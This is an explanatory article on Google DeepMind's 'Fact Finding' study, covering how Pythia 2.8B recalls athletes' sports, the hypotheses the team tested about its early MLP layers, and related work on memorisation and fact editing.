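# DeepMind's "Fact Finding" study and what its negative result says about reverse-engineering language models

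## What did the DeepMind team set out to explain, and how far did it narrow the problem?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. That behaviour comes from the network's weights, often billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Some researchers hope to reverse-engineer all or nearly all of a model, down to those weights, an aim known as ambitious interpretability. Factual recall is an obvious test for it. A capable language model will complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The weights must therefore store the fact in some form, which a full account of the model would have to describe.

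In December 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The team tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, recalls which sport an athlete plays. After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person, they could identify which layers look up the sport but could not explain how the neurons in those layers do it.

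### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, about 50,000 entries. "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each, while rarer names break into several. The model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and from then on keeps a running vector at each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it, so that if x is the vector at the "Jordan" position before a layer, the vector after the layer is

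x + a + m

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP layer. Pythia 2.8B has 32 such layers, which researchers number from 0. At the end a last matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "basketball" should score highest.

Attention heads move information between positions. The model makes its prediction at the word "of", so some head has to carry information there from "Jordan". Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately, and each has about 10,000 neurons in Pythia 2.8B. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The curve lets an MLP layer compute things that no weighted sum could.

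A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "plays basketball", usually as a direction in vector space. A circuit is a set of components that together compute something, often new features from simpler ones. For example, the components that lead from the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" to "basketball" form a circuit. Interpretability researchers had mostly traced circuits with only a handful of components, starting at the output and working backwards through the components that mattered most.

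Superposition makes this much harder. A model in superposition represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each feature over many of them, so individual neurons respond to many unrelated things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in a smaller Pythia model. Three neurons in one early layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Only their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. This works because two different phrases can never occupy the same position, so the model rarely has to separate two of them at once.

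### What researchers knew about stored facts in 2023

Earlier researchers had mostly tried to find where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements, then added noise to the embeddings of each statement's subject. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original value of one internal vector at a time. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and most of the effect at that position came from MLP layers. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also built ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

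The editing results are weaker evidence about where facts are stored than they first appear. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing weights far from where this kind of tracing places a fact can also change it. Nanda later argued, in reply to a reader of *Fact Finding*, that ROME leaves the old fact in place and adds a stronger one that overrides it.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves through GPT-2 and GPT-J by switching off parts of each model and measuring what was lost. In GPT-2, switching off the early MLP layers at the subject's last token removed about 88% of the subject's recognisable attributes from the vector there, compared with less than 30% for the attention layers. Preventing the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper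 layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They inferred three steps: early MLP layers add many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token, information about the question reaches the final position, and attention heads there extract the attribute the question is about. They saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions. Evan Hernandez and colleagues added that reading a relation such as "plays the sport of" off the enriched vector amounts to applying a linear map, a very simple operation on vectors.

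By late 2023, researchers understood the process in outline: early MLP layers turn a name into facts, but nobody had shown how their neurons do so. Gurnee and colleagues had come closest, with evidence that early neurons combine tokens into phrases, but their method finds the neurons that go with a feature without explaining the computation. The DeepMind team set out to explain how these neurons produce facts. Two years later, outside researchers Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. Working with neurons has since come to look more promising. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features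 in a large learned dictionary.

### Why athletes

The team chose facts about people because it wanted a case in which superposition was very likely. "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" are different people, so a model cannot attach a profession to "Adam" or to "Smith" alone. It has to respond to the combination, a logical AND of the two tokens. Some tokens are exceptions because they appear in only one famous name. Anthropic researchers, writing in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2024, suspected that the model they were studying had tied "tennis" to the first name "Serena" alone, but needed the full names for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth.

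Compression also helps a model store facts, because there are always more facts that would improve its predictions, whereas it needs to learn a procedure only once. Gurnee and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-3, with about five million neurons, could recognise more people than that, in which case it could not have a separate neuron for each. Facts about different people, like phrases, interfere little with each other because names such as "Jordan" and "Ruth" appear at different positions in a text. Sports facts also had many examples for each answer. Gurnee suggested athletes to the team, who were content to explain one narrow case properly and only conjectured that other facts work the same way.

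### The dataset

Google DeepMind's second post describes the experiment. Each prompt began with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the unfinished sentence about another athlete. The example made Pythia much better at the task, and golf was a safe choice because the answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. The team picked Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the task competently for a large number of athletes.

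The team began with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the roughly 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They acknowledge that this introduces some selection bias. If the model had never learned the sports of a thousand athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, it would get about 333 right. A filter that checked only for correct answers would keep those 333 athletes, even though the model had no stored fact about their sports for the researchers to find. The 50% threshold should remove many of these cases, since a model should be less confident when guessing, but the team did not estimate how many remained.

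Because of the filter, Pythia scores 100% on this dataset, and every accuracy figure that follows is relative to that score. A simplified version that scores 90% agrees with the full model on nine in ten of the athletes the full model gets right, while guessing would agree on about a third.

### Working back from the answer

The team started at the model's output and looked for the components that produce the answer. Their main tool was ablation, which means replacing a component's output with an average, with zero or with its value on another input, to see what depends on it. For example, the researchers ran the model on Tim Duncan, who played basketball, and George Brett, who played baseball. They then substituted one component's output from the Brett run into the Duncan run, but only along the direct route from that component to the final scores. If the lead of "basketball" over "baseball"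 shrank, the component had been raising the score of "basketball" relative to "baseball".

Few components had much effect. The interesting ones were attention heads in the middle and later layers, most of which attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name. Their outputs pushed the scores towards the right sport with no further processing, so the sport had to be present at the name. Head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20) stood out. It affected the scores directly and also copied information about the sport back into the residual stream at the name, where the next five most important heads read it. An outside re-implementation of the circuit, AutoCircuit's *Sports players official*, also has one main head and five secondary ones, though its programmers warn that the exact set of connections is open to interpretation.

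An attention head that always attends to the same position only applies a linear map to the activations there. The team could therefore replace everything from layer 16 onwards at the name with a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activations. Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples, but the team built this one from the model's weights, by multiplying the matrices of L16H20 with the unembedding weights for the three sports. It scored 98%. Some of its errors come from long names, where L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier token because the athlete is already identifiable before the name ends.

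The team then applied the same probe to the residual stream at earlier layers. It gave the right sport for about 90% of athletes at layer 6, and its accuracy improved little after layer 8. Most of the computation that finds the sport therefore happens in the first quarter of the model.

### Removing the context

A model might look up Michael Jordan's sport because the prompt is about sports, or it might do so whenever the name appears. To test which, the team gave Pythia only the marker that opens a text followed by the athlete's name, with no golf example and no "Fact:", and applied the probe to the last token of the name. Accuracy fell only a little.

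This supports the team's idea of a multi-token embedding, a vector that early layers produce for an entity whose name spans several tokens, and from which the entity's attributes can be read linearly. Like the ordinary embedding of a single token, it doesn't depend on what comes before it. The researchers could therefore ignore all the text before the name, which simplified the problem considerably.

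It holds for names but not for everything early layers do. For their fifth post, Nanda and colleagues ran Pythia on ordinary text, cut the context before a token to at most nine tokens, and compared the vectors with those from the full text. In the earliest layers, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, so distant text still had some influence even there. The similarity was lowest on punctuation and on words like "and" or "of".

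### Down to five layers

The model still has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", and only attention can do that. Disabling the attention heads in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic for the lookup, but replacing the output of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with its average did little damage. The model therefore seems to combine the parts of the name in its first two layers, after which MLP layers alone do the lookup at a single position.

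With these simplifications combined, the Google DeepMind team's reduced circuit scored 85% when it stopped after MLP layer 6, and up to 94% when it included more layers. Stopping at layer 6 was a judgement call. Fidelity rose fairly steadily as they added layers, and they write that almost any end point from layer 4 to layer 15 would have worked, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. They think the later MLP layers only strengthen a signal that is already there. That may be mostly right, but strengthening alone should not change which of the three sports ranks highest, and the later layers correct the answer for roughly one athlete in eleven. Either the model is still looking up some facts after layer 6, or the later layers clean the signal as well as amplify it.

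The first two layers allowed further cuts. In Pythia the attention heads and the MLP layer of each layer work in parallel, so MLP layer 0 sees nothing but the token's own embedding. It is in effect a second table of embeddings. MLP layer 1 turned out to matter little: averaging it away lowered accuracy from 85% to 81% for the circuit that ends at layer 6, and from 94% to 90% for the one that ends at layer 15. For athletes whose names have exactly two tokens, the team could also freeze the attention heads, so that they always mix the two positions in fixed proportions, at almost no extra cost. All that then reaches layer 2 is a sum:

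v = e₁(first name) + e₂(last name) + b

Here e₁ and e₂ are lookup tables with one vector for each token, and b is a constant. Because the tables differ, the model can tell "Duncan" the first name from "Duncan" the surname. The team suspected that longer names work in a similar way but did not investigate this.

This sum, MLP layers 2 to 6 and the final linear readout form what Nanda and colleagues call the effective model. In their third post, they report that it is 86% accurate on two-token names from the filtered dataset, so an explanation of it would still leave out about one athlete in seven. The effective model is much smaller than Pythia, but it comes from a real language model and was not trained separately for the purpose.

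The team had narrowed its problem to how five MLP layers turn v, the sum of two name vectors, into a sport. This step cannot be linear. Any linear readout of v would give "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" the same total score for basketball as "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", since the two pairs contain the same four name tokens. Pythia has to get the first pair right without concluding that the second pair play basketball too, so the neurons' nonlinear activation functions must contribute. The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and the team had only 1,500 athletes to test them on. Nanda and colleagues count this as a weakness of their analysis, because many different explanations could fit so few facts.

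## What did the tests show about how the layers look up a sport?

In its third post, Google DeepMind describes two hypotheses about how the effective model's five MLP layers turn v into a sport: single-step detokenization, and hash and lookup. The team stated both in a strong form so that experiments could contradict them, and didn't expect either to be exactly right. The experiments ruled out both strong forms. A weaker version of hash and lookup survived, partly because it is hard to test.

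### Two hypotheses

Detokenization means combining several tokens into one concept, such as a phrase or a person. A single neuron can do this with an AND. Suppose one input is 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the surname is Jordan. The neuron

ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, gives 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for any other name. The GELU, the activation function in Pythia's neurons, can do nearly the same.

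Under the single-step detokenization hypothesis, athletes share neurons, because a separate neuron for each athlete would leave no superposition. A neuron that serves both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan computes (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan). It also fires for Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan, and it promotes facts about Tim Duncan whenever Michael Jordan's name appears. But each athlete has many neurons, and each neuron serves a different set of athletes, so the correct facts add up and the errors mostly cancel. Every neuron reads the name tokens directly and outputs all the stored facts about the athletes it serves, so in principle one MLP layer could do the whole lookup. If this is right, the five layers should work in parallel without using each other's output, and the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete.

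Under hash and lookup, the early layers turn v into a code. A hash function maps inputs to outputs that look random, so that similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The code for "Michael Jordan" would be almost orthogonal (at right angles) to the code for "Michael Smith", although the two names share a token. Later layers then look up the sport for each code, and all the facts are stored in this lookup. Hashing takes no knowledge of athletes, and even an MLP layer with random weights should be decent at it.

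Hashing is useful because it is hard for a neuron to pick out particular full names from sums of tokens. Before its activation function, a neuron that reads v adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for Michael, 0.6 for Jordan, 0.3 for Tim and 0.8 for Duncan, and the neuron fires above 1. Michael Jordan gets 1.5 and Tim Duncan gets 1.1, so it fires for both. But it also fires for Michael Duncan, who gets 1.7, more than either real player. Tim Jordan gets 0.9. Changing the scores can't solve this, because the two swapped names always have the same total as the two real ones (here 2.6). If both real names are above the threshold, at least one swapped name must be too. If each full name has its own code, a neuron can respond to the codes of real basketball players and not to other codes.

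The strong form of hash and lookup predicts that the early layers process famous and unknown names in the same way, and that the sport cannot be read from the residual stream until the lookup begins. Unlike single-step detokenization, it also allows different facts about one person to depend on different neurons. For example, one neuron could respond to the codes of basketball players and another to the codes of people who play for Chicago teams.

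### Testing for a single step

To find out whether the layers use each other's output, the team cut the connections between them. For each pair of MLP layers, it replaced what the later layer received from the earlier one with an average, and left the earlier layer's direct contribution to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the connection began at layer 2. The effect was larger on the model's loss than on its accuracy, which is normal when many components contribute to an answer, because losing one rarely changes which sport the model ranks first. When a reader later asked whether the five layers might all do the same computation in parallel, Nanda cited this experiment as evidence that they don't.

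Google DeepMind still considers the result only weak evidence against single-step detokenization, because layer 2 might do something trivial, such as doubling the surname's embedding, and layer 3 might depend on that. Cutting the connection between them would then hurt performance even though the layers compute nothing meaningful together.

A second experiment used nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia can recall, including his sport, his team, the year the NBA drafted him, his shirt number and his role in the film *Space Jam*. The researchers set each neuron in layers 2 to 6 to its average value, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the log probability of the right answer to each question. If the same neurons retrieve every fact, a neuron that matters for Jordan's sport should matter as much for his team. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate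 one between his draft year (1984) and the year of an Olympics he played in (1992), perhaps because both are years.

This rules out neurons that write everything about Jordan at once, though the experiment tested no other athlete. There could still be neurons that recognise the name and write a few of the facts. Removing single neurons can give misleading results if other neurons compensate for the loss, but that shouldn't happen under single-step detokenization, where each neuron works independently.

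The most direct test asked whether the neurons that pass the sport on to the attention heads compute the AND themselves. For this the team used a measure called non-linear excess. Let A mean "the first name is Michael" and B "the surname is Jordan", and let E be a neuron's average activation over all names that fit a description. The non-linear excess is

E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(not A and not B)

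The four terms correspond to names like Michael Jordan, Keith Jordan, Michael Smith and Keith Smith. A neuron that computes an AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that computes an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A linear neuron that adds 2 for Michael and 3 for Jordan gives 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. A positive value therefore means that the neuron's response to the full name is greater than the separate effects of the first and last names added together.

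The team paired about 100 first names with about 100 surnames and computed each neuron's excess before and after its GELU. Since v is a sum, a neuron that reads only v should have no excess before the GELU. Any excess there means that earlier neurons have already computed an AND and passed it on. The researchers added up the excess that arose in the neurons' own GELUs, weighted by each neuron's direct effect on L16H20, the head they had used to build their probe. They then divided this sum by the total excess that reached the probe. The median ratio was about 23%, so for a typical athlete less than a quarter of the effect came from neurons that computed the AND themselves and sent it straight to the head.

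The team calls this strong evidence against single-step detokenization, but warns against relying heavily on such a complex experiment. It involved many subjective choices, such as which neurons to leave out and whether to treat a negative excess before the GELU as zero. The results seemed robust to these choices, and the ratio stayed far below 100% even when the team tried to allow for ANDs in the negative part of the GELU. The 23% may understate how much of the lookup happens in one step, because some neurons only amplify a sport signal that is already present. If one neuron computes the AND in a single step and another amplifies it, the amplified part counts against the hypothesis. None of the three tests is conclusive alone, but the strong hypothesis fails all of them for different reasons.

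Research on ordinary words also points to more than one step. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that a model normally reads as one token ("po" and "or" for "poor") and measured how closely the model's late-layer vector for the split word matched the one for the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, attention in layer 1 passes on a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the last piece. Removing that MLP layer's output lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the output of MLP layer 0 lowered it by a similar amount, so the process depends on more than one MLP layer.

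They also scaled the MLP layer's output up and down. The similarity changed smoothly, so they conclude that the layer blends its inputs continuously rather than retrieving words as separate table entries. That conclusion seems too strong, because they scaled the output after the layer had computed it, and gradually scaling up a table entry could produce the same smooth curve. Their method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't cover most athletes' names.

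### Testing for hashing

The early layers clearly do more than hash names. If they only did that, a linear probe should predict the sport no better than chance in those layers, then improve suddenly once the lookup begins. The team trained probes on 80% of the two-token names and tested them on the other 20%, using ten random splits. Even on the summed tokens, before any of the five layers, accuracy was about 50%, against 33% for guessing, probably because some name tokens belong to only one athlete. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, but it increased significantly between layers 4 and 5, so the later layers may specialise in lookup to some extent.

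The researchers then combined all the single-token first names and surnames in their dataset, and compared the resulting names of real athletes with the made-up ones. MLP layers produced larger outputs for the real athletes' names. This was already true in layer 1, which isn't part of the effective model. A pure hash would treat both kinds of name alike. Nanda and colleagues consider this weaker evidence than the probes, because a model could hash all names but have a more efficient routine for common ones.

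The best evidence for hashing comes from a test of linear structure. If an MLP layer were linear, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between these two averages and divided it by the distance measured with arbitrary unknown names in place of the swapped ones. A score of 0% means the linear structure is intact, and 100% means the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than the unknown names are.

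Most of the MLP layers scored 60 to 70%, with layer 2 slightly lower. Some of this is expected, since MLP layers are nonlinear by design. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the weights, the score was only 20 to 40%, so training must have made the layers better at breaking linear structure. Using pairs of unknown names made no significant difference, which also fits hashing, since a hash should work on any name. The residual stream changes more slowly because it still contains the original sum, and its score rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

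These tests don't show that breaking linear structure is the layers' main function. Google DeepMind thinks the finding matters beyond factual recall because it suggests that MLP layers mix features whether or not the model needs them mixed. For example, other researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find features such as "the token 'the' in mathematical texts", a combination that an MLP layer might represent even if the model never uses it.

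### The baseball neuron

The lookup involves many neurons, but a few were meaningful on their own. The most notable, neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), tends to activate more on baseball players than on other athletes. Its ROC AUC is 89.3%, so a random baseball player activates it more strongly than a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Through L16H20 it raises the score of "baseball" and lowers that of "football". Replacing it with its average value raised Pythia's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. Those losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 85%, 75% and 57% for the right answer, a large effect for one neuron out of about 50,000.

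The baseball neuron looks like the kind of neuron that a lookup stage would contain, but it doesn't explain the lookup. Pythia still usually gets baseball players right without it, so other neurons must carry much of the same information. The neuron's input weights overlap with the directions that represent baseball in the residual stream, so it partly amplifies an answer that earlier layers have already computed. When the researchers removed those directions from its input, its ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so it must also use other information. The team couldn't say what that information is or how layers 2 to 4 produce it.

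The neuron also doesn't seem to represent only baseball. In news articles it activated in baseball-like contexts and sometimes for other sports such as cricket, but on Wikipedia it also activated on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's post on the website LessWrong suggested that "goal" might signal that the text isn't about American football, which has no goalkeepers. This explanation would fit the neuron's negative effect on "football", but nobody in the exchange tested it.

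The team also tested whether the neuron responds to information specific to each athlete. It should respond to something unique in each player's vector if layer 5 looks up codes, but to a "plays baseball" signal that all the players share if the layer only amplifies. For each athlete, the researchers removed the part of the vector that a combination of the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors could reproduce, which took out about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. The neuron's ROC AUC on the remainder was about 60%, where 50% is chance, which seemed to favour lookup.

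This result could be an illusion, as one of the researchers later realised. If every baseball player's vector is the same "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise, combinations of 1,500 such vectors reproduce that direction only imperfectly. Some of the shared signal then survives the removal, and the neuron responds to it. Both explanations therefore predict the result.

### Why partial hashing is hard to refute

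The team's "partial hash and lookup" hypothesis is that the layers mostly hash and then look up, but that the hashing layers also contain some information about the sport, which later layers reinforce. There is good reason to expect this, because even if the early layers did pure hashing at some point in training, further training would push them to favour names the model needs to recognise.

But this version can accommodate nearly every result. Under it, probe accuracy rises smoothly because the early layers hold some information about the sport, and outputs are larger for known names because training has adapted the hash to them. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much early information would be too much. To refute it, researchers would have to measure how far the final answer depends on a code specific to each name and how far it depends on a sport signal that builds gradually. The projection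 test was meant to separate the two, but it couldn't. Google DeepMind writes that its evidence broadly supports partial hash and lookup, which is fair, but the evidence also fits layers that gradually form a noisy guess about the sport with no distinct hashing stage.

The tests also covered only two hypotheses. Nanda and colleagues note that many others are possible, and describe these two as reflecting Nanda's fairly idiosyncratic gut feeling. Their argument that there may be no understandable mechanism to find is separate from these experiments.

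### Limits of the design

The dataset contained only about one fact for every 33 neurons in the five layers. The team expects Pythia to know more than 50,000 facts in total, so most of what these neurons store probably has nothing to do with the athletes in the dataset. A neuron's activity on an athlete's name might help look up the sport or some other fact about that person, or it might be noise from a neuron used mainly for other names.

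The experiments also covered only one small model and one kind of fact, with three possible answers, and most used only two-token names. Nanda and colleagues suspect that recall with several steps or a richer structure may work differently.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, later extended part of the result to three larger models, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Using the same set of athletes, they found a range of layers in each model over which probes for the sport quickly became more accurate. This suggests the lookup is not peculiar to Pythia, but a probe can't show whether neurons in those layers hash names or do something else.

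### Would editing a fact reveal where it is?

In the comments on Nanda and colleagues' first post, a reader named Roger Dearnaley proposed a different experiment. Researchers would change one athlete's sport in the dataset and retrain layers 2 to 6 on all the athletes, with the attention frozen and a penalty for moving weights away from their original values. They would then look at which weights moved. Repeating this for the same athlete would show how consistent the pattern is, and repeating it for other athletes, or for an unrelated fact such as a player's number, would show how widely the model spreads each fact. Dearnaley thought this could distinguish single-step detokenization from hashing and from other mechanisms the team hadn't considered.

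Nanda replied that this resembles ROME, whose edits only drown out the old fact. He also said that training a model to give a new answer doesn't show whether the old fact was edited or was cancelled by an addition in another layer. In the second case, the weights that changed might have had no part in storing the old fact.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for what Nanda said about ROME. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, they edited facts in three models with ROME and its successor MEMIT, then trained a single mask that sets a small share of the edited weights to zero. On edits not used to train it, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 68 to 82% of cases, so the old facts must still have been in the model. The edits worked mainly by writing a signal so strong that later attention layers read it in place of the original fact.

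Dearnaley's version may do better, because it changes only the layers that do the lookup. Guo and colleagues tried something similar. They retrained selected parts of a model to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained the edited model on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back when they had edited components chosen by causal tracing, the method behind ROME, compared with about 20% when they had edited only the lookup layers. Probes on the early layers also detected much less information about the original sport after edits to the lookup layers.

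Nanda's objection still applies within the five layers, because layer 6 could learn to cancel a fact that layers 2 to 5 still produce. Anyone who runs Dearnaley's experiment would need to probe each layer to check that the old sport is gone before drawing conclusions from which weights changed.

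## Should memorised facts have an understandable mechanism at all?

Google DeepMind's team may have failed to explain the five layers because it tested the wrong hypotheses. In its fourth post, the team considers another possibility, that looking up unrelated facts may involve no meaningful intermediate steps. This argument doesn't rule out an understandable mechanism, because a lookup can have an understandable design even if its intermediate values mean nothing.

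### The argument

Google DeepMind calls a task pure memorisation if earlier examples don't help with new ones, apart from showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help much in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, the examples reveal a rule. The post illustrates the difference with two sets of red and blue points. In one set the colours are random, so the only way to learn them is point by point. In the other the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and anyone who knows the clusters can predict the colour of a new point.

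A microfeature is a property specific to one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature is a property that many examples share and that could support a general rule, such as belonging to a particular cluster. The terms follow statistical physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas and a macrostate gives only quantities like temperature and pressure. Some macrofeatures are irrelevant to the task. For example, many athletes share the first name George, but the name is little help in predicting their sport.

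The argument has four premises:

1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to find the answer. If one did, it would also help with new examples, and the task wouldn't be pure memorisation.
2. On a finite set of inputs, every intermediate state of a network is a weighted mixture of microfeatures.
3. Such a mixture means something to a person only if it matches a macrofeature. Here it has no reason to match one, because there are no relevant macrofeatures and the network doesn't need irrelevant ones.
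4. A circuit explanation breaks a computation down into simple operations on meaningful intermediate states.

Pure memorisation therefore has no circuit explanation except the trivial one of listing every input with its answer. "Plays basketball" would be a very useful macrofeature, but it doesn't count because it is the answer the network has to produce.

In a made-up example, a network with two neurons stores the sports of four athletes. Neuron 1 pushes the answer towards basketball and neuron 2 pushes it towards baseball, so the network answers "basketball" if neuron 1's activation is larger.

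| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 2 | 1 | basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 0 | 1 | basketball |
| George Brett | 2 | 3 | −1 | baseball |
| Babe Ruth | 0 | 1 | −1 | baseball |

All four answers are right, but neither neuron separates the two sports. Neuron 1 is more active for George Brett than for Tim Duncan, and neuron 2 is more active for Michael Jordan than for Babe Ruth. An exact description of neuron 1 is

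3 × (is Michael Jordan) + 1 × (is Tim Duncan) + 2 × (is George Brett)

which is just its column of the table. The numbers are also partly arbitrary: adding 5 to both of Jordan's activations would change no answer. Training only has to find columns that combine to give the right answers.

Any neuron can be described this way, including one that generalises. A neuron in an image classifier can also be described as a table, with one entry for each image. But if the high entries all belong to images with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a vertical edge on the left" is a shorter description, and it predicts how the neuron will respond to new images. The argument therefore holds only if neurons that store facts have no shorter description.

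### How much it rules out

Recalling real facts is rarely pure memorisation. To form an English plural, a model can usually add "s" and memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls this memorisation with rules of thumb, and accepts that researchers could look for meaningful features behind the rules. Recalling which sport an athlete plays is a mild case. A probe on the name tokens alone did better than guessing, and the cultural origin of a name might also be a clue. But Pythia did significantly better than the team thought such clues would allow, so the task was probably still mostly memorisation.

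Facts about the same person can also depend on each other. A player's team determines his sport, so a model could look up "Chicago Bulls" and infer basketball from it. The team would then be a meaningful intermediate step in a task that looks like memorisation. However, "Fact Finding" tested nine facts about Michael Jordan and found that his sport and his team depended on largely different neurons, which is some evidence against this kind of inference.

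Memorisation also seems to be a matter of degree inside the weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) splits weight matrices into components according to how sharply the model's loss curves when they change. Components with high curvature tend to serve many examples, while flatter ones may serve only a few. Fact recall, arithmetic and logical reasoning depend on these components to different degrees. The components used for arithmetic look more like those for memorised text, even though arithmetic follows a general rule. However, a rarely used component could contain precise structure rather than memorised material.

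A more serious limitation of the argument is that a mechanism can be understandable without meaningful intermediate states. For example, a program can store athletes' sports in a hash table, where it converts each name to an address and reads the sport stored there. An address such as 4,172 has no meaning in terms of athletes or sports, but a programmer can explain exactly how the lookup works. The argument therefore rules out only explanations that depend on meaningful intermediate states, and hash and lookup was an attempt at a different kind.

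Google DeepMind accepts this point. Its example is bagging, a machine learning method that combines many weak classifiers. Each neuron might be slightly better than chance at recognising basketball players, with errors unrelated to those of other neurons, and the network would add up their outputs. No single neuron would have a clear meaning, but a researcher could still explain why the sum is reliable. The team doesn't know how to search efficiently through such hypotheses, because each one it refutes leaves similar ones that are still possible and often harder to test. It also doubts that such an explanation would be very useful in practice without meaningful intermediate states. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't imply that there is nothing to understand.

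The post also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how, for example by tracing it back to training data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, took a similar approach with the Pythia family, tracking how the loss on memorised sequences changed during training and which weights were responsible. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting, and the researchers could remove memorised material from the final model by intervening on a small set of influential weights. This helps explain how the material got into the weights, but not how the finished network looks it up.

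Small networks trained only to memorise would be the cleanest test of the argument, because researchers can make sure the training data contains no rules of thumb. The team's first post mentions such experiments, but the fourth leaves them out. The researcher Lawrence Chan said in a comment that this was because all the results were negative. Without the details, other researchers can't tell which explanations the team tried, or whether its methods would have detected an understandable design.

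### Building a network that stores facts

Another approach is to design a network that stores facts, which Dugan and colleagues contrast with the "forensic" approach of poking at a trained model's neurons. If researchers can calculate weights that store facts as efficiently as trained ones, they will fully understand at least one mechanism for doing so.

There is a theoretical limit to how efficiently a network can store facts. If it has to store F facts, each with one of V possible answers, specifying each answer takes log₂ V bits, so the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log V. Trained language models come close to this rate of growth.

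In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reach the same rate with calculated weights, provided the answers' vectors aren't too tightly clustered. They give each answer a short code, a list of numbers whose length grows with log V. In the MLP layer, random weights control how strongly each hidden neuron responds to each input. With these fixed, the researchers solve linear equations to find the other weights needed to turn each input into its answer's code. A final matrix expands the code into a vector that gives the right answer the highest score.

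A trained MLP layer still needs about 20 times fewer weights than the constructed one to store the same facts. The gap narrows to about 4 times when the two-part layout is kept but gradient descent, the usual training method, sets the weights of both parts. Most of the inefficiency therefore seems to come from the calculated weights, not the layout. Dugan and colleagues also found that one measure of how easily the answers' vectors can be told apart predicts the size of both constructed and trained layers very well. Trained layers seem to be subject to the same geometric constraint, though they could satisfy it differently.

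The same group later found a simpler recipe, which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, base on an old model of memory. A Hebbian memory compares a query with every stored input and adds up the stored answers, weighted by similarity:

output(q) = Σ vᵢ K(kᵢ, q)

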